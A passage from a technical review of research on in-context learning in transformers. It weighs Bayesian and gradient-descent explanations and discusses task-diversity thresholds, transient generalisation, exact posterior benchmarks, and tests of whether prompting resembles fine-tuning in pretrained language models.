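A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the network is Bayesian with a broader prior. If the prior can be chosen after seeing the results, no single prompt can refute the account, because a prior concentrated on a suitable slope can produce any prediction. But a fixed prior constrains predictions across many prompts. For example, given noiseless examples with inputs 10 and 20 and a slope of 1, the one-step gradient rule from the small prompt, w = Σxᵢyᵢ/6, gives a slope of about 83, while any prior with some weight near 1 gives a slope close to 1. The normal prior is also constrained,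 since it has no free parameters once the noise level is known, and it still matches the transformer's predictions on new prompts.

This flexible account can't predict which prior a network will end up with. It fits memorisation at 64 tasks and generalisation at 32,768 equally well, so it doesn't explain the threshold between them. It needs a further principle that determines the prior.

In another experiment, Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, which produces more weights near zero and more extreme ones than a normal distribution does. The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and beyond it the transformer approached the best predictor for Laplace tasks, which is not ridge regression. A built-in preference for ridge regression would not explain this result, so the broader prior seems to depend on the training tasks.

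### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues propose such a principle. They argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and they apply Bayesian reasoning to training as well as to the prompt. In their theory, training is a contest between the memorising and the generalising predictor. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it includes the list. After T training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

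γT^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. ΔC is how much more complex the memorising predictor is. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor, took the smallest file size, and raised it to a power β. The transformer's prediction should be a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights set by these odds.

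Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours generalisation. As T grows, evidence for the memorising predictor accumulates and eventually outweighs its complexity. A longer list of training tasks increases ΔC and shrinks ΔL, so the switch to memorisation comes later.

The exponent 1 − α is essential to the theory, because an ideal Bayesian learner with a preference for simplicity would have memorised the list in Raventós and colleagues' experiment. On a prompt with 16 examples, not knowing which of the 32,768 tasks generated the prompt adds at most log(32,768), or 10.4, to the memorising predictor's total log loss. Under the normal prior, the same uncertainty adds about 15. Memorising the list therefore reduces the loss by about 5 per prompt, or more than 600 million over 128 million prompts. Storing the list's 262,144 numbers at 32 bits each takes less than 6 million in the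 same units. The theory predicts generalisation only because it assumes that networks learn much less from each prompt than an ideal learner would. Wurgaft and colleagues justify this assumption by observing that losses in practice fall roughly as a power of the amount of data. When they removed the exponent, the theory predicted memorisation much too early.

They tested the theory in three settings:

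| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the next ball from an urn | Averages over the urns seen in training | Counts the balls so far and adds one to each type |
| Linear regression | Averages over the listed tasks | Ridge regression |
| Labelling a noisy item | Recalls labels from training and ignores the prompt | Copies the labels of similar items in the prompt |

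In the urn setting with 8 types of ball, for example, if two of four draws are red, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of (2 + 1)/(4 + 8), or 25%.

For each combination of setting and architecture, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 transformers on lists of different lengths. They fitted the theory's three free parameters, α, β and γ, to some of the list lengths and training times, and compared the theory with the transformers' predictions on others as well. Over 72 such combinations, the theory explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for regression. The average rank correlation for urns was 0.97, and the average agreement for classification was 0.92. Because the theory has only three free parameters for every 11 training runs, these results are good evidence that the transformers' outputs are described by a blend of the two predictors that shifts with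 training time and list length.

The evidence for the complexity measure is weaker. In three of the classification conditions, the theory worked only after Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. The fitted penalty on complexity also fell as the feed-forward layers got wider. This agrees with the finding that larger networks memorise more, but the penalty isn't derived from the theory.

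The theory is also only partly Bayesian about the prompt, since the weights on the two predictors depend on training and not on the prompt. A fully Bayesian learner would use the prompt to update these weights too. For the prompt from the unlisted task w = −1, fixed equal weights give the average of 3 and −2.5, which is 0.25. A fully Bayesian learner that started with equal weights would predict almost exactly −2.5, because the examples are about 12,000 times more probable under the normal prior than under the list of two tasks. Such a learner could do well on both listed and new tasks. With 1,024 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer did worse than ridge regression on new tasks and worse than the memorising predictor on listed ones, which looks more like a fixed blend. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the theory only to prompts from listed tasks and leave new tasks to future work.

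### Generalisation that disappears with longer training

Longer training can make a network worse at new tasks if the network switches from generalising to memorising. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports this for a classification task in which the prompt always contained an example with the right label. The transformers first learned to solve the task by copying that label. With much longer training, they gradually switched to using labels stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study of the same setting had stopped training before in-context learning declined.

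Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, examined the same effect in regression. They trained two-layer transformers on 8-dimensional problems with a noise variance of 0.125. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards ridge regression's error, then rose to the memorising predictor's. With 362 or more, the transformers approached ridge regression and stayed there.

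Their explanation also weighs loss against complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the cost of a solution after n samples is roughly

n · loss + λ log n,

where λ counts the parameters that the solution effectively uses. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.001 but raises λ by 100, it becomes the cheaper solution after about 1.4 million samples. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for their trained networks and found that it rose with the number of tasks, passing the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary generalisation began. Above 32 tasks the estimate levelled off, possibly because those networks had memorised the tasks only approximately.

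Since n grows faster than log n, this formula implies that every network should eventually memorise, however long the list. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their transformers with long lists never did. They leave the reason open, mentioning limited capacity and too little training among the possibilities.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that longer training above the threshold only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers got closer to both predictors but approached the memorising predictor faster. The two observations are compatible. If a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 3 to 2 while its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 4 to 2, it has moved towards both and is no longer nearer to ridge regression. The disagreement is over what happens later in training. Wurgaft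 and colleagues expect these networks to turn away from ridge regression eventually, after a training time that grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw no such turn in their longest runs. A finite run can't rule out a later turn, so whether a permanent threshold exists remains unsettled.

Later work suggests that both outcomes are possible. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses documents generated from a mixture of topics. The data needed to learn the general solution depends on vocabulary size and does not grow with the number of topics, while the specialised solution needs more data for each added topic. With enough topics, the model therefore learns the general solution first and later replaces it with the specialised one. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context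 learning in transformers* (2026), by contrast, proposes a critical number of tasks above which memorisation never begins. Its transformers learned sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With more than about 256 chains, they memorised only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggests that they would memorise none beyond about 5,000.

The two competing predictors may also overlap. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning still relied partly on the prompt. The two strategies shared parts of the network, and in-context learning emerged quickly only because the later strategy was slowly developing alongside it. The paper also describes a training setup in which in-context learning persisted.

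### Four competing algorithms

Two predictors are not always enough to describe a transformer's behaviour. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated from lists of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with 10 symbols. They compared the transformers with four algorithms, two that search the list for chains that resemble the prompt and two that use only the prompt. Within each pair, one counts single symbols and the other counts transitions between neighbouring symbols.

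The choice of statistic matters because single-symbol counts ignore order. In a two-symbol version, for example, counting the symbols in the sequence A B A B A gives B a probability of 2/5 of coming next. Counting transitions, and adding one to each count, gives it a probability of 3/4, because both earlier A's were followed by B.

With many chains, the transformers ended up using only transitions from the prompt, while with few they relied on the list. With intermediate numbers, they started with the list, switched to the prompt, and slowly returned to the list. A weighted average of the four algorithms matched the transformers' outputs almost perfectly. Park and colleagues fitted separate weights at every stage of training, so a close match is not surprising. Better evidence is that weights fitted only on listed chains predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

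Park and colleagues note that the list-based and prompt-based approaches are both Bayesian, with different priors. This is true of the algorithms that count transitions, but an algorithm that ignores the order of the symbols discards evidence about the chain, so it can't give the full posterior under either prior. Early training therefore includes behaviour that matches neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor.

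The number of chains needed also depended heavily on the setup. A transformer four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it relied only on transitions in the prompt. With only two symbols, even 2,048 chains were too few. A threshold measured in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another, and these results can't be used to estimate one for language models.

### An exact theory for linear attention

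For a single layer of linear attention, theorists can calculate where the transition happens. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, did so for regression with M listed tasks in d dimensions, where d is large. They measured generalisation by the error on new tasks minus the error on listed tasks. With noiseless outputs, long prompts and plentiful training data, this gap is

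1 − M/d when M < d, and 0 when M > d.

The transition comes when there are as many tasks as dimensions, because the layer can learn only which directions the tasks occupy. Its output is a fixed matrix applied to Σyᵢxᵢ, so it can't store a list of separate tasks. With half as many tasks as dimensions, half of the directions never occur in training, and the layer misses the half of a new task that lies in them. Once the tasks span every direction, the layer no longer misses any part of a new task. By comparison, the memorising predictor needs a number of training tasks that grows exponentially with d to do well on new tasks.

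In 8 dimensions this theory would put the transition near 8 tasks, about 2,000 times below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured. A softmax transformer can store individual tasks instead of generalising, which the linear layer cannot do. Lu and colleagues also define the threshold differently, as the point where new tasks become as easy as listed ones, while Raventós and colleagues use the point where more training stops favouring the list. In small nonlinear transformers, Lu and colleagues found a transition at slightly fewer tasks than dimensions, but they trained these models repeatedly on a fixed set of prompts.

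The linear layer can also lose its ability to generalise during training. The *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* has 10 dimensions and prompts of 100 examples. Its error on test prompts rises during training when the task diversity is 10, but falls steadily when it is 100. The training loss falls in both cases.

Training on more tasks helps only if they resemble the test tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the exact theory to training and test tasks that vary in different directions. When these directions were poorly aligned, adding training tasks could increase the error. On a Bayesian reading, more tasks give the layer a more accurate prior for the training family, and that prior shrinks its estimates in the directions where the test tasks vary most.

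## Small transformers compared with exact posterior probabilities

Most of the comparisons so far used only the model's prediction at the query for each prompt. The best prediction under squared error is the posterior mean, so a transformer trained this way doesn't need to compute the rest of the posterior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) shows that very different posteriors can have the same mean. For example, suppose the task is to learn a linear function of two inputs, and the prompt contains a single example, x = (1, 1) with output 1. A Gaussian prior and a prior that makes weights of zero likely both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5) for the weights, so both give a mean prediction of 0 for the query (1, −1). But the Gaussian prior gives a predictive distribution with one peak, at 0, while the other prior gives one with two peaks, near 1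 and −1, because either weight alone could explain the example.

Testing whether a transformer matches more than the posterior mean requires a task with a known posterior and a network that outputs a distribution. However, the work covering the widest range of tasks still used squared error.

### Mixtures of function families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained 12-layer transformers on several families of functions at once. For each prompt they picked a family at random, then a function from that family. The posterior mean is then a weighted average with one prediction per family:

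Σᵢ βᵢ fᵢ(prompt), with βᵢ ∝ αᵢ pᵢ(prompt).

Here fᵢ is the posterior mean within family i, αᵢ is how often that family appeared in training, and pᵢ is the probability of the prompt under that family.

In the cleanest test, the functions were linear with 10 weights and no noise. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine came from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the prompt has one example, with a first input of 1, other inputs whose squares add up to 9, and an output of 2. The other nine weights must then contribute −1 in the first family and 5 in the second. A contribution of −1 is about 3.8 times as probable as one of 5, so the posterior probability β is 0.79 for the first family and 0.21 for the second. The posterior mean of the first weight is 1.75, a value that no function in either family has.

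The transformer's errors were almost exactly those of this mixture at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also collected the transformer's predictions at 20 inputs, solved for the implicit model's weights that produce them, and found that these weights almost matched the posterior mean. This match is better evidence than the similar errors, since two predictors can make different predictions and still have the same error.

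Panwar and colleagues argue that a transformer therefore doesn't need to recognise the task before solving it, because one formula does both. But a network that solved the prompt separately for each family and then weighted the answers would produce the same outputs, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two methods.

Transformers trained on many other function families, including sparse linear functions (with most weights zero) and sums of sine waves, gave similar results. The evidence is weaker for some of these families because the posterior mean could not be calculated, and the transformer was compared with a sampling approximation or a strong conventional method instead. The sine-wave experiments also tested where the prior comes from. On short prompts, the transformer's predictions favored whichever frequencies, low or high, had been more common in training.

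Trained transformers did not always give the Bayesian answer. On a mixture of ordinary and sparse linear functions, the transformer at first used least squares for both. The ordinary functions had larger outputs and probably dominated the loss, since rescaling the outputs to equal variance solved the problem.

The transformer departed most clearly from the exact posterior on unseen families of functions. Ten inputs give 55 squares and pairwise products, and each family used a fixed set of 10 of them. Panwar and colleagues trained on between 10 and 5,000 of the 29 billion possible sets. The transformer did badly on new sets when it had trained on few, but as the number grew it came to do equally well on new and familiar sets, although its performance on familiar ones fell somewhat. This is the task-diversity effect that Raventós and colleagues found, but with whole families instead of single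 tasks.

Small transformers often resemble gradient descent, even though the posterior mean is the best prediction. An earlier version of the paper, *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), suggests that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a network of limited capacity can implement. Mahankali and colleagues proved this for a single linear attention layer, but it remains a hypothesis for larger networks. One supporting argument is that gradient descent reaches the optimum on convex problems, but that optimum is the posterior mean only if the loss includes the right penalty.

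### Wind tunnels

Transformers can learn full distributions when researchers design the training for it. Müller and colleagues did this for predictions. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) did it for the posterior over a model's parameters, by adding a component that turns random noise into posterior samples. On real datasets, the samples were about as good as those from standard methods that start from scratch on each dataset. These results don't show that training on text leads transformers to learn full distributions.

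Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured how closely small transformers match exact posterior probabilities. They used tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels, in which the posterior can be computed exactly and there are far too many hypotheses for a network to memorise. In one task, 20 inputs map one-to-one onto 20 outputs. Once 16 pairs have been shown, the correct prediction for a new input gives each of the 4 remaining outputs a probability of 1/4, which is an entropy of 2 bits.

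In another task, the network tracks the hidden state of a hidden Markov model with five states. Each sequence begins with the Markov model's probabilities, so only the state is unknown. In a simpler example with two states, A and B, the state persists with probability 0.9, and a certain symbol has probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. Starting from 50%, seeing this symbol raises the probability of A to 73%. The state may then change, which lowers the probability to 68%, a drop that would not occur when inferring a fixed task. A second identical symbol raises it to 85%.

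Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters came very close to the exact answers. The average error in entropy was 0.003 bits for the one-to-one task. For the hidden Markov task, it was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, 20, and 0.029 bits on sequences of length 50. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly. For the hidden Markov task, they report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) of 0.018. These figures are inconsistent, because with that divergence the average distance can be at most 0.0074. Either distance would be a close match. On linear regression with 3 weights and 6 examples, the divergence was larger, at 0.034 nats.

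The one-to-one task is a weak test of Bayesian inference because a model can get the exact posterior by spreading the probability evenly over the outputs that have not appeared yet. No rule this simple gives the exact posterior in the hidden Markov task.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared architectures. Mamba is a recurrent network in which each input determines what stays in the running state. The recall task requires looking up one of 16 pairs in the prompt.

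| Architecture | One-to-one task, error in bits | Hidden Markov task, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

They conclude that Bayesian inference needs three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating a belief as the hidden state changes, and retrieving items by content. They also conclude that only transformers have all three. But on the hidden Markov task, the transformer in this table had about 650 times the error of their best transformer, although the two were almost the same size. If the training setup matters that much, the LSTM's failure may not be a limit of its architecture. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, which also used data from hidden Markov models, an LSTM beat the transformers. The transition probabilities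 in those experiments came from five concepts that the weights could store, whereas here they were new in every sequence.

### Sources of unknown structure

In *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026), the network also had to infer the structure of the data. In one task, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of hidden values, one with 2 possibilities and one with 8, and the two values follow separate Markov chains. The assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence. A predictor that works out the assignment has to learn two transition tables with 4 and 64 entries, instead of one with 256. The table gives the extra loss per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that knows everything about the sequence.

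| Predictor | Extra loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian predictor | 0.038 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134 and 0.143 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training | 0.040 and 0.040 |

The two-layer transformers did no better than a predictor that misses the structure, while the larger ones found nearly all of it.

Low training loss already implies a match on sequences like those in training, so Feder and Urbanke also calculated what the Bayesian predictor would do on other sequences. They took transformers trained on 64 labels with a fixed assignment to pairs and scrambled the labels. A Bayesian predictor whose prior rules out the truth continues to incur extra loss, however long the sequence. In one setting, they calculated that this extra loss would approach 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's extra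 loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. A predictor that counted transitions between labels would eventually have lower loss than both. Matching the Bayesian predictor's errors is much stronger evidence than matching its successes, because many good predictors succeed on the same sequences.

Another test measured predictions just after a symbol's first appearance, when the sequence has given no direct evidence about what follows it. In a family where all symbols tend to have the same successors, the transformer's loss was 0.79 bits lower than that of a uniform guess in one setting, but the difference was less than 0.0005 bits in a family without this shared tendency. The transformer used evidence from other symbols only where its training made that evidence relevant.

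### What interventions show, and what geometry suggests

Feder and Urbanke note that matching loss does not show that a network computes a posterior. They suggest that attention selects and adds up the relevant evidence, and that the feed-forward layers turn the totals into a forecast. For a Markov chain with two symbols, attention would count what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, and the feed-forward layers would apply the add-one rule. Softmax attention returns averages, so the network would also need the number of occurrences. The add-one rule gives 67% for three out of four but 74% for 30 out of 40, although the fractions are equal.

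Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar division of labour in three stages. The first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses that conflict with the evidence, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. Attention routes information, and the feed-forward layers do most of the arithmetic.

Some of the evidence comes from interventions. Removing any one layer raised the error in the one-to-one task more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. A version trained without attention in the top two layers had an error on the hidden Markov task of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at length 50. These results show that the network depends on those parts and that late attention matters for long sequences, but they don't show what the parts compute. Removing a layer from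 almost any trained network worsens its performance, because later layers rely on that layer's output.

The evidence for the three stages is geometric, and some of it is doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues report that first-layer keys for different tokens are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the average should be about √(2/(192π)), or 0.058, for vectors spread evenly over all directions, so the trained keys are barely different from random ones. In the last layers, attention outputs lie along a curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior. This shows that the outputs vary with uncertainty, as they must if the predictions are right, but not that the network uses the curve to compute anything.

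The claim about feed-forward layers is based on linear probes for the posterior's entropy. Agarwal and colleagues trained each probe on the activations before a block and tested it on the activations after that block. The caption to these results gives the sign two opposite meanings, so it is unclear which changes count as improvements. Even if the sign were clear, the probe would measure how easily the entropy can be read from the activations, not which block calculated it. Changing the stored counts and checking the forecast would directly test which layers do which part of the calculation.

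A companion paper by the same researchers, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), derives how training shapes an attention head. Attention shifts towards tokens whose values reduce the loss more than average, and those values adapt to the positions that attend to them. The researchers compare this to expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between assigning data to groups and updating the groups. They call the comparison an interpretive framework. The derivation holds for any task trained on this kind of loss, so it can't explain by itself why training would produce a posterior.

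Changing the prompt can reveal more than changing the network. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* tested a transformer on continuing several interleaved series of vectors, each marked by a label. When a series resumed, the first prediction had to rely on the label, while later ones could also use the vectors that followed. Giving the wrong label ruined the first prediction but barely affected the later ones. The researchers then made every series pass through the same vector on resuming, so that only the label could identify the series for the second prediction. With two series, the error on that prediction rose from about 0.01 to about 1. Later predictions also stayed poor, although the vector after the shared one was enough to identify the series. A Bayesian predictor would have combined the label with the vectors. This failure would not show on ordinary prompts,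 where either clue is enough after the first step.

### Beliefs recovered from simulated continuations

Aswadi and colleagues describe earlier work in which Shai and colleagues used linear probes to read the posterior over hidden states from a transformer's activations. Training such a probe requires already knowing the posterior. Aswadi and colleagues instead recover the posterior from the transformer's output.

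Suppose a transformer has learned to predict coin flips, where each sequence has its own bias and all biases are equally likely. After 32 flips with 5 heads, the exact probability that the next flip is heads is 6/34, or 18%. The method draws the next flip from the transformer's prediction, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this many times. The proportion of heads might settle near 12% in one run and near 25% in another. If the transformer's predictions are exactly Bayesian, these final proportions are samples from its posterior over the bias. This follows from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. If reordering the flips never changes their joint probability (exchangeability), the sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a bias first and then flipped that coin independently, and the long-run proportion of heads is that bias. Starting from an empty prompt gives samples from the prior. For a trained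 transformer, both sets of samples closely followed the exact distributions.

For regression, Aswadi and colleagues let the transformer generate outputs for random inputs and fitted each completed sequence by least squares. With 8 training tasks, this method recovered a prior concentrated on those tasks when the prompt was empty, and the memorising predictor's posterior when the prompt came from one of them. Training on more tasks moved the recovered posterior towards the generalising predictor's. In a task of drawing balls from an urn, this shift appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the next-token predictions at the same prompt length.

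On regression prompts from unlisted tasks, the samples from the transformer trained on 8 tasks matched neither posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the transformer departs from both posteriors on these prompts or its continuations break the exchangeability that the method requires. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on similarly short task lists made errors close to the memorising predictor's, so small errors that build up over a long continuation are a plausible cause. Checking the method's conditions directly requires so much computation that other researchers who tried it on a transformer for tabular data got inconclusive results.

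## Tests for gradient descent in pretrained language models

The evidence discussed so far for the gradient-descent account comes from transformers trained on artificial prompts. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues extended the account to models pretrained on ordinary text, describing in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on examples of one task, which changes its weights. In their view, putting the examples in the prompt has a similar effect even though the weights stay fixed.

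This claim differs from the one von Oswald and colleagues made about regression, because gradient descent would in effect update the language model itself instead of a small implicit model. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call this the strong correspondence. They point out that the two gradients have little in common, because a linear model's gradient is a short formula, while a language model's has to be computed through all its layers.

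### Attention rewritten as a weight change

Dai and colleagues start with a linear layer that has weights W₀ and learns by gradient descent. Each training example adds the product of an error signal eᵢ and an input xᵢ to the weights. For a new input x, the layer then outputs

W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues apply the same algebra in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and split its sum into two parts, one for the tokens of the query text and one for the tokens of the prompt examples. For a query vector q, the output is

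(W_query + ΔW) q, with ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ,

where the sum in ΔW runs over the example tokens and W_query is the same sum over the tokens of the query text. Without examples, the head would output W_query q, so the examples act like a change of weights. Dai and colleagues call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients", because they take the place of the error signals.

The algebra is correct, but it only regroups the terms of a sum, so it holds for any weights, including random ones. With the inputs as keys and the outputs as values, the small prompt with examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) gives a ΔW of 8/6 = 4/3 after scaling by 1/6. This is one gradient step, and it lowers the loss on the examples from 3.25 to 0.14. If the value matrix has the opposite sign, ΔW is −4/3 and the loss rises to 10.8. The same algebra describes both cases, so it can't show that the weight change reduces the error on the examples.

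Even the reversed layer descends some loss. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, note that ΔW is exactly one gradient step from W = 0 on

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²,

the error in predicting each value from its key. The reversed layer takes a step towards fitting outputs of −2 and −3. *Learning without training* makes a more general point, that any change G added to the weights is a gradient step on the loss −trace(GᵀW). A suitable loss therefore always exists, and the gradient-descent account is informative only if the loss measures error on the task. That requires the values to carry information about task errors, as they do in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. The algebra gives no reason to expect this in a model pretrained on text.

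The models that Dai and colleagues tested also use softmax attention, which they acknowledge may be more complex than their linear version. Chlon and Huang give the exact expression for one softmax head:

output = (1 − α) · (output from the query text) + α · (output from the examples),

where α is the share of attention that goes to the examples. If α is 0.8, the contribution of the query text shrinks to a fifth of its original size. The examples therefore do more than add a term to a fixed starting point, and the value of α changes with the query vector.

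### How closely prompting and fine-tuning agree

Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used up to 32 examples for each of six classification tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a review (SST-2) or the topic of a news article (AG News). To make fine-tuning resemble prompting as closely as possible, they updated only the key and value matrices and took one gradient step on each example, in the order of the prompt. Some of the properties they list as common to both methods, such as the order of the examples, are therefore shared by design.

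The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| Measure | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without examples | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy with examples in the prompt | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Share of the errors fixed by fine-tuning that prompting also fixed | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |
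| Cosine between attention weights when prompted and before fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| Cosine between attention weights when prompted and after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 |

Dai and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence for implicit fine-tuning. But the share of fixed errors leaves out the errors that only prompting fixed. On SST-2, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while prompting raised it to 92.7%. Prompting was therefore right and fine-tuning wrong on at least 18.8% of all questions. The share of fixed errors on this task was 91.8%, slightly below the prompted model's overall accuracy. The share exceeded overall accuracy on four of the six tasks, so there is some agreement between the methods, but the questions one method fixes may be easy for any method to fix.

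The other similarities are low. A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, and 90 degrees would mean no similarity. Dai and colleagues compared the changes in attention output with random changes, which had a cosine of about zero. This is a weak baseline, because a random change usually makes a model worse, while prompting and fine-tuning both make it better. Two useful changes may resemble each other whatever mechanism produces them. In Fan's Bayesian account, prompting and fine-tuning both approximate the same posterior predictive, so their outputs could agree even if prompting is not a form of gradient descent.

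Dai and colleagues found further support by modifying attention to imitate momentum, a technique that carries part of each gradient step over into later ones. They added a fading sum of earlier values to the attention output. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, as they note, the addition also strengthens the influence of recent tokens, which earlier work had found helpful for language modelling. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that attention performs gradient descent.

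### Untrained models as a control

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that the main similarity measure can make unrelated changes look similar. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose the output without examples is a vector z of length 1, prompting adds a random vector r of length √3, and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′ of the same length. In a space with many dimensions, both new outputs have a length of about 2, so scaling halves them. Subtracting z then leaves (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Because both contain −z/2, their cosine is 1/4 even though r and r′ are unrelated. Dai and colleagues reported two averages, both below this figure. Without the scaling, the average similarity in the replication fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

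Deutch and colleagues then ran the same comparison on untrained models. An untrained model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows can't come from an optimiser learned in training. They also compared changes in attention weights instead of the weights themselves. The table gives averages over the five tasks they reported.

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
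|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only the embeddings and normalisation layers trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The first measure provides no evidence for the strong correspondence, since the untrained model scored as high as the trained one. The second measure is less clear, since the trained model scored much higher on one sentiment task (0.31 against 0.05) but slightly lower on another. Deutch and colleagues overstate this part of their results when they conclude that untrained models do comparably well.

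They also pointed out that information moves through the network differently in in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model processes a prompt, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on the gradient, which starts at the final prediction and passes back through the later layers. A forward pass can't supply that gradient to an early layer. The regression constructions avoid this problem because each step needs only the inputs and residuals that earlier layers have computed.

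Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of fine-tuning without this backward flow. They read a next-token prediction directly from each layer's output, measured its loss, and used that loss to update only that layer. Average similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights, although both measures fell on AG News. The new method also made larger updates, which might explain part of the gain. The scores remained low, and Deutch and colleagues leave open whether a weaker correspondence holds.

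### Sparse weights and later checkpoints

Shen and colleagues tested whether ordinary pretraining produces weights that perform gradient descent, not only whether such weights exist. They state the claim as an equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent for any pretrained transformer and any well-defined task. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and they acknowledge that it may be too strong. Even if it is false, pretrained models may still do something like gradient descent on some tasks.

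Shen and colleagues first compared the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. LLaMA-7B's token vectors have 4,096 entries. If a token combines an input and an output of that size, the key and query matrices have 8,192 rows and columns. The construction needs 4,096 ones in each matrix and zeros everywhere else, so more than 99.99% of the entries must be zero. Shen and colleagues counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA-7B and found far fewer.

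This comparison rules out those exact matrices, but many other sets of weights perform the same computation. In the small prompt, each token is a pair (x, y), and the key matrix is [1 0; 0 0], which is three-quarters zeros. If the network stored every token rotated by 45 degrees, the matching key matrix would be [½ ½; ½ ½], which has no zeros. With the other matrices rotated to match, the predictions would stay the same. Training doesn't favour one set of coordinates over all its rotations, so a dense matrix is weak evidence against the gradient descent explanation.

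Shen and colleagues also object that the construction divides by the number of examples, so its weights would have to change with prompt length. This objection is valid for linear attention, but softmax attention largely avoids the problem because it produces an average instead of a sum.

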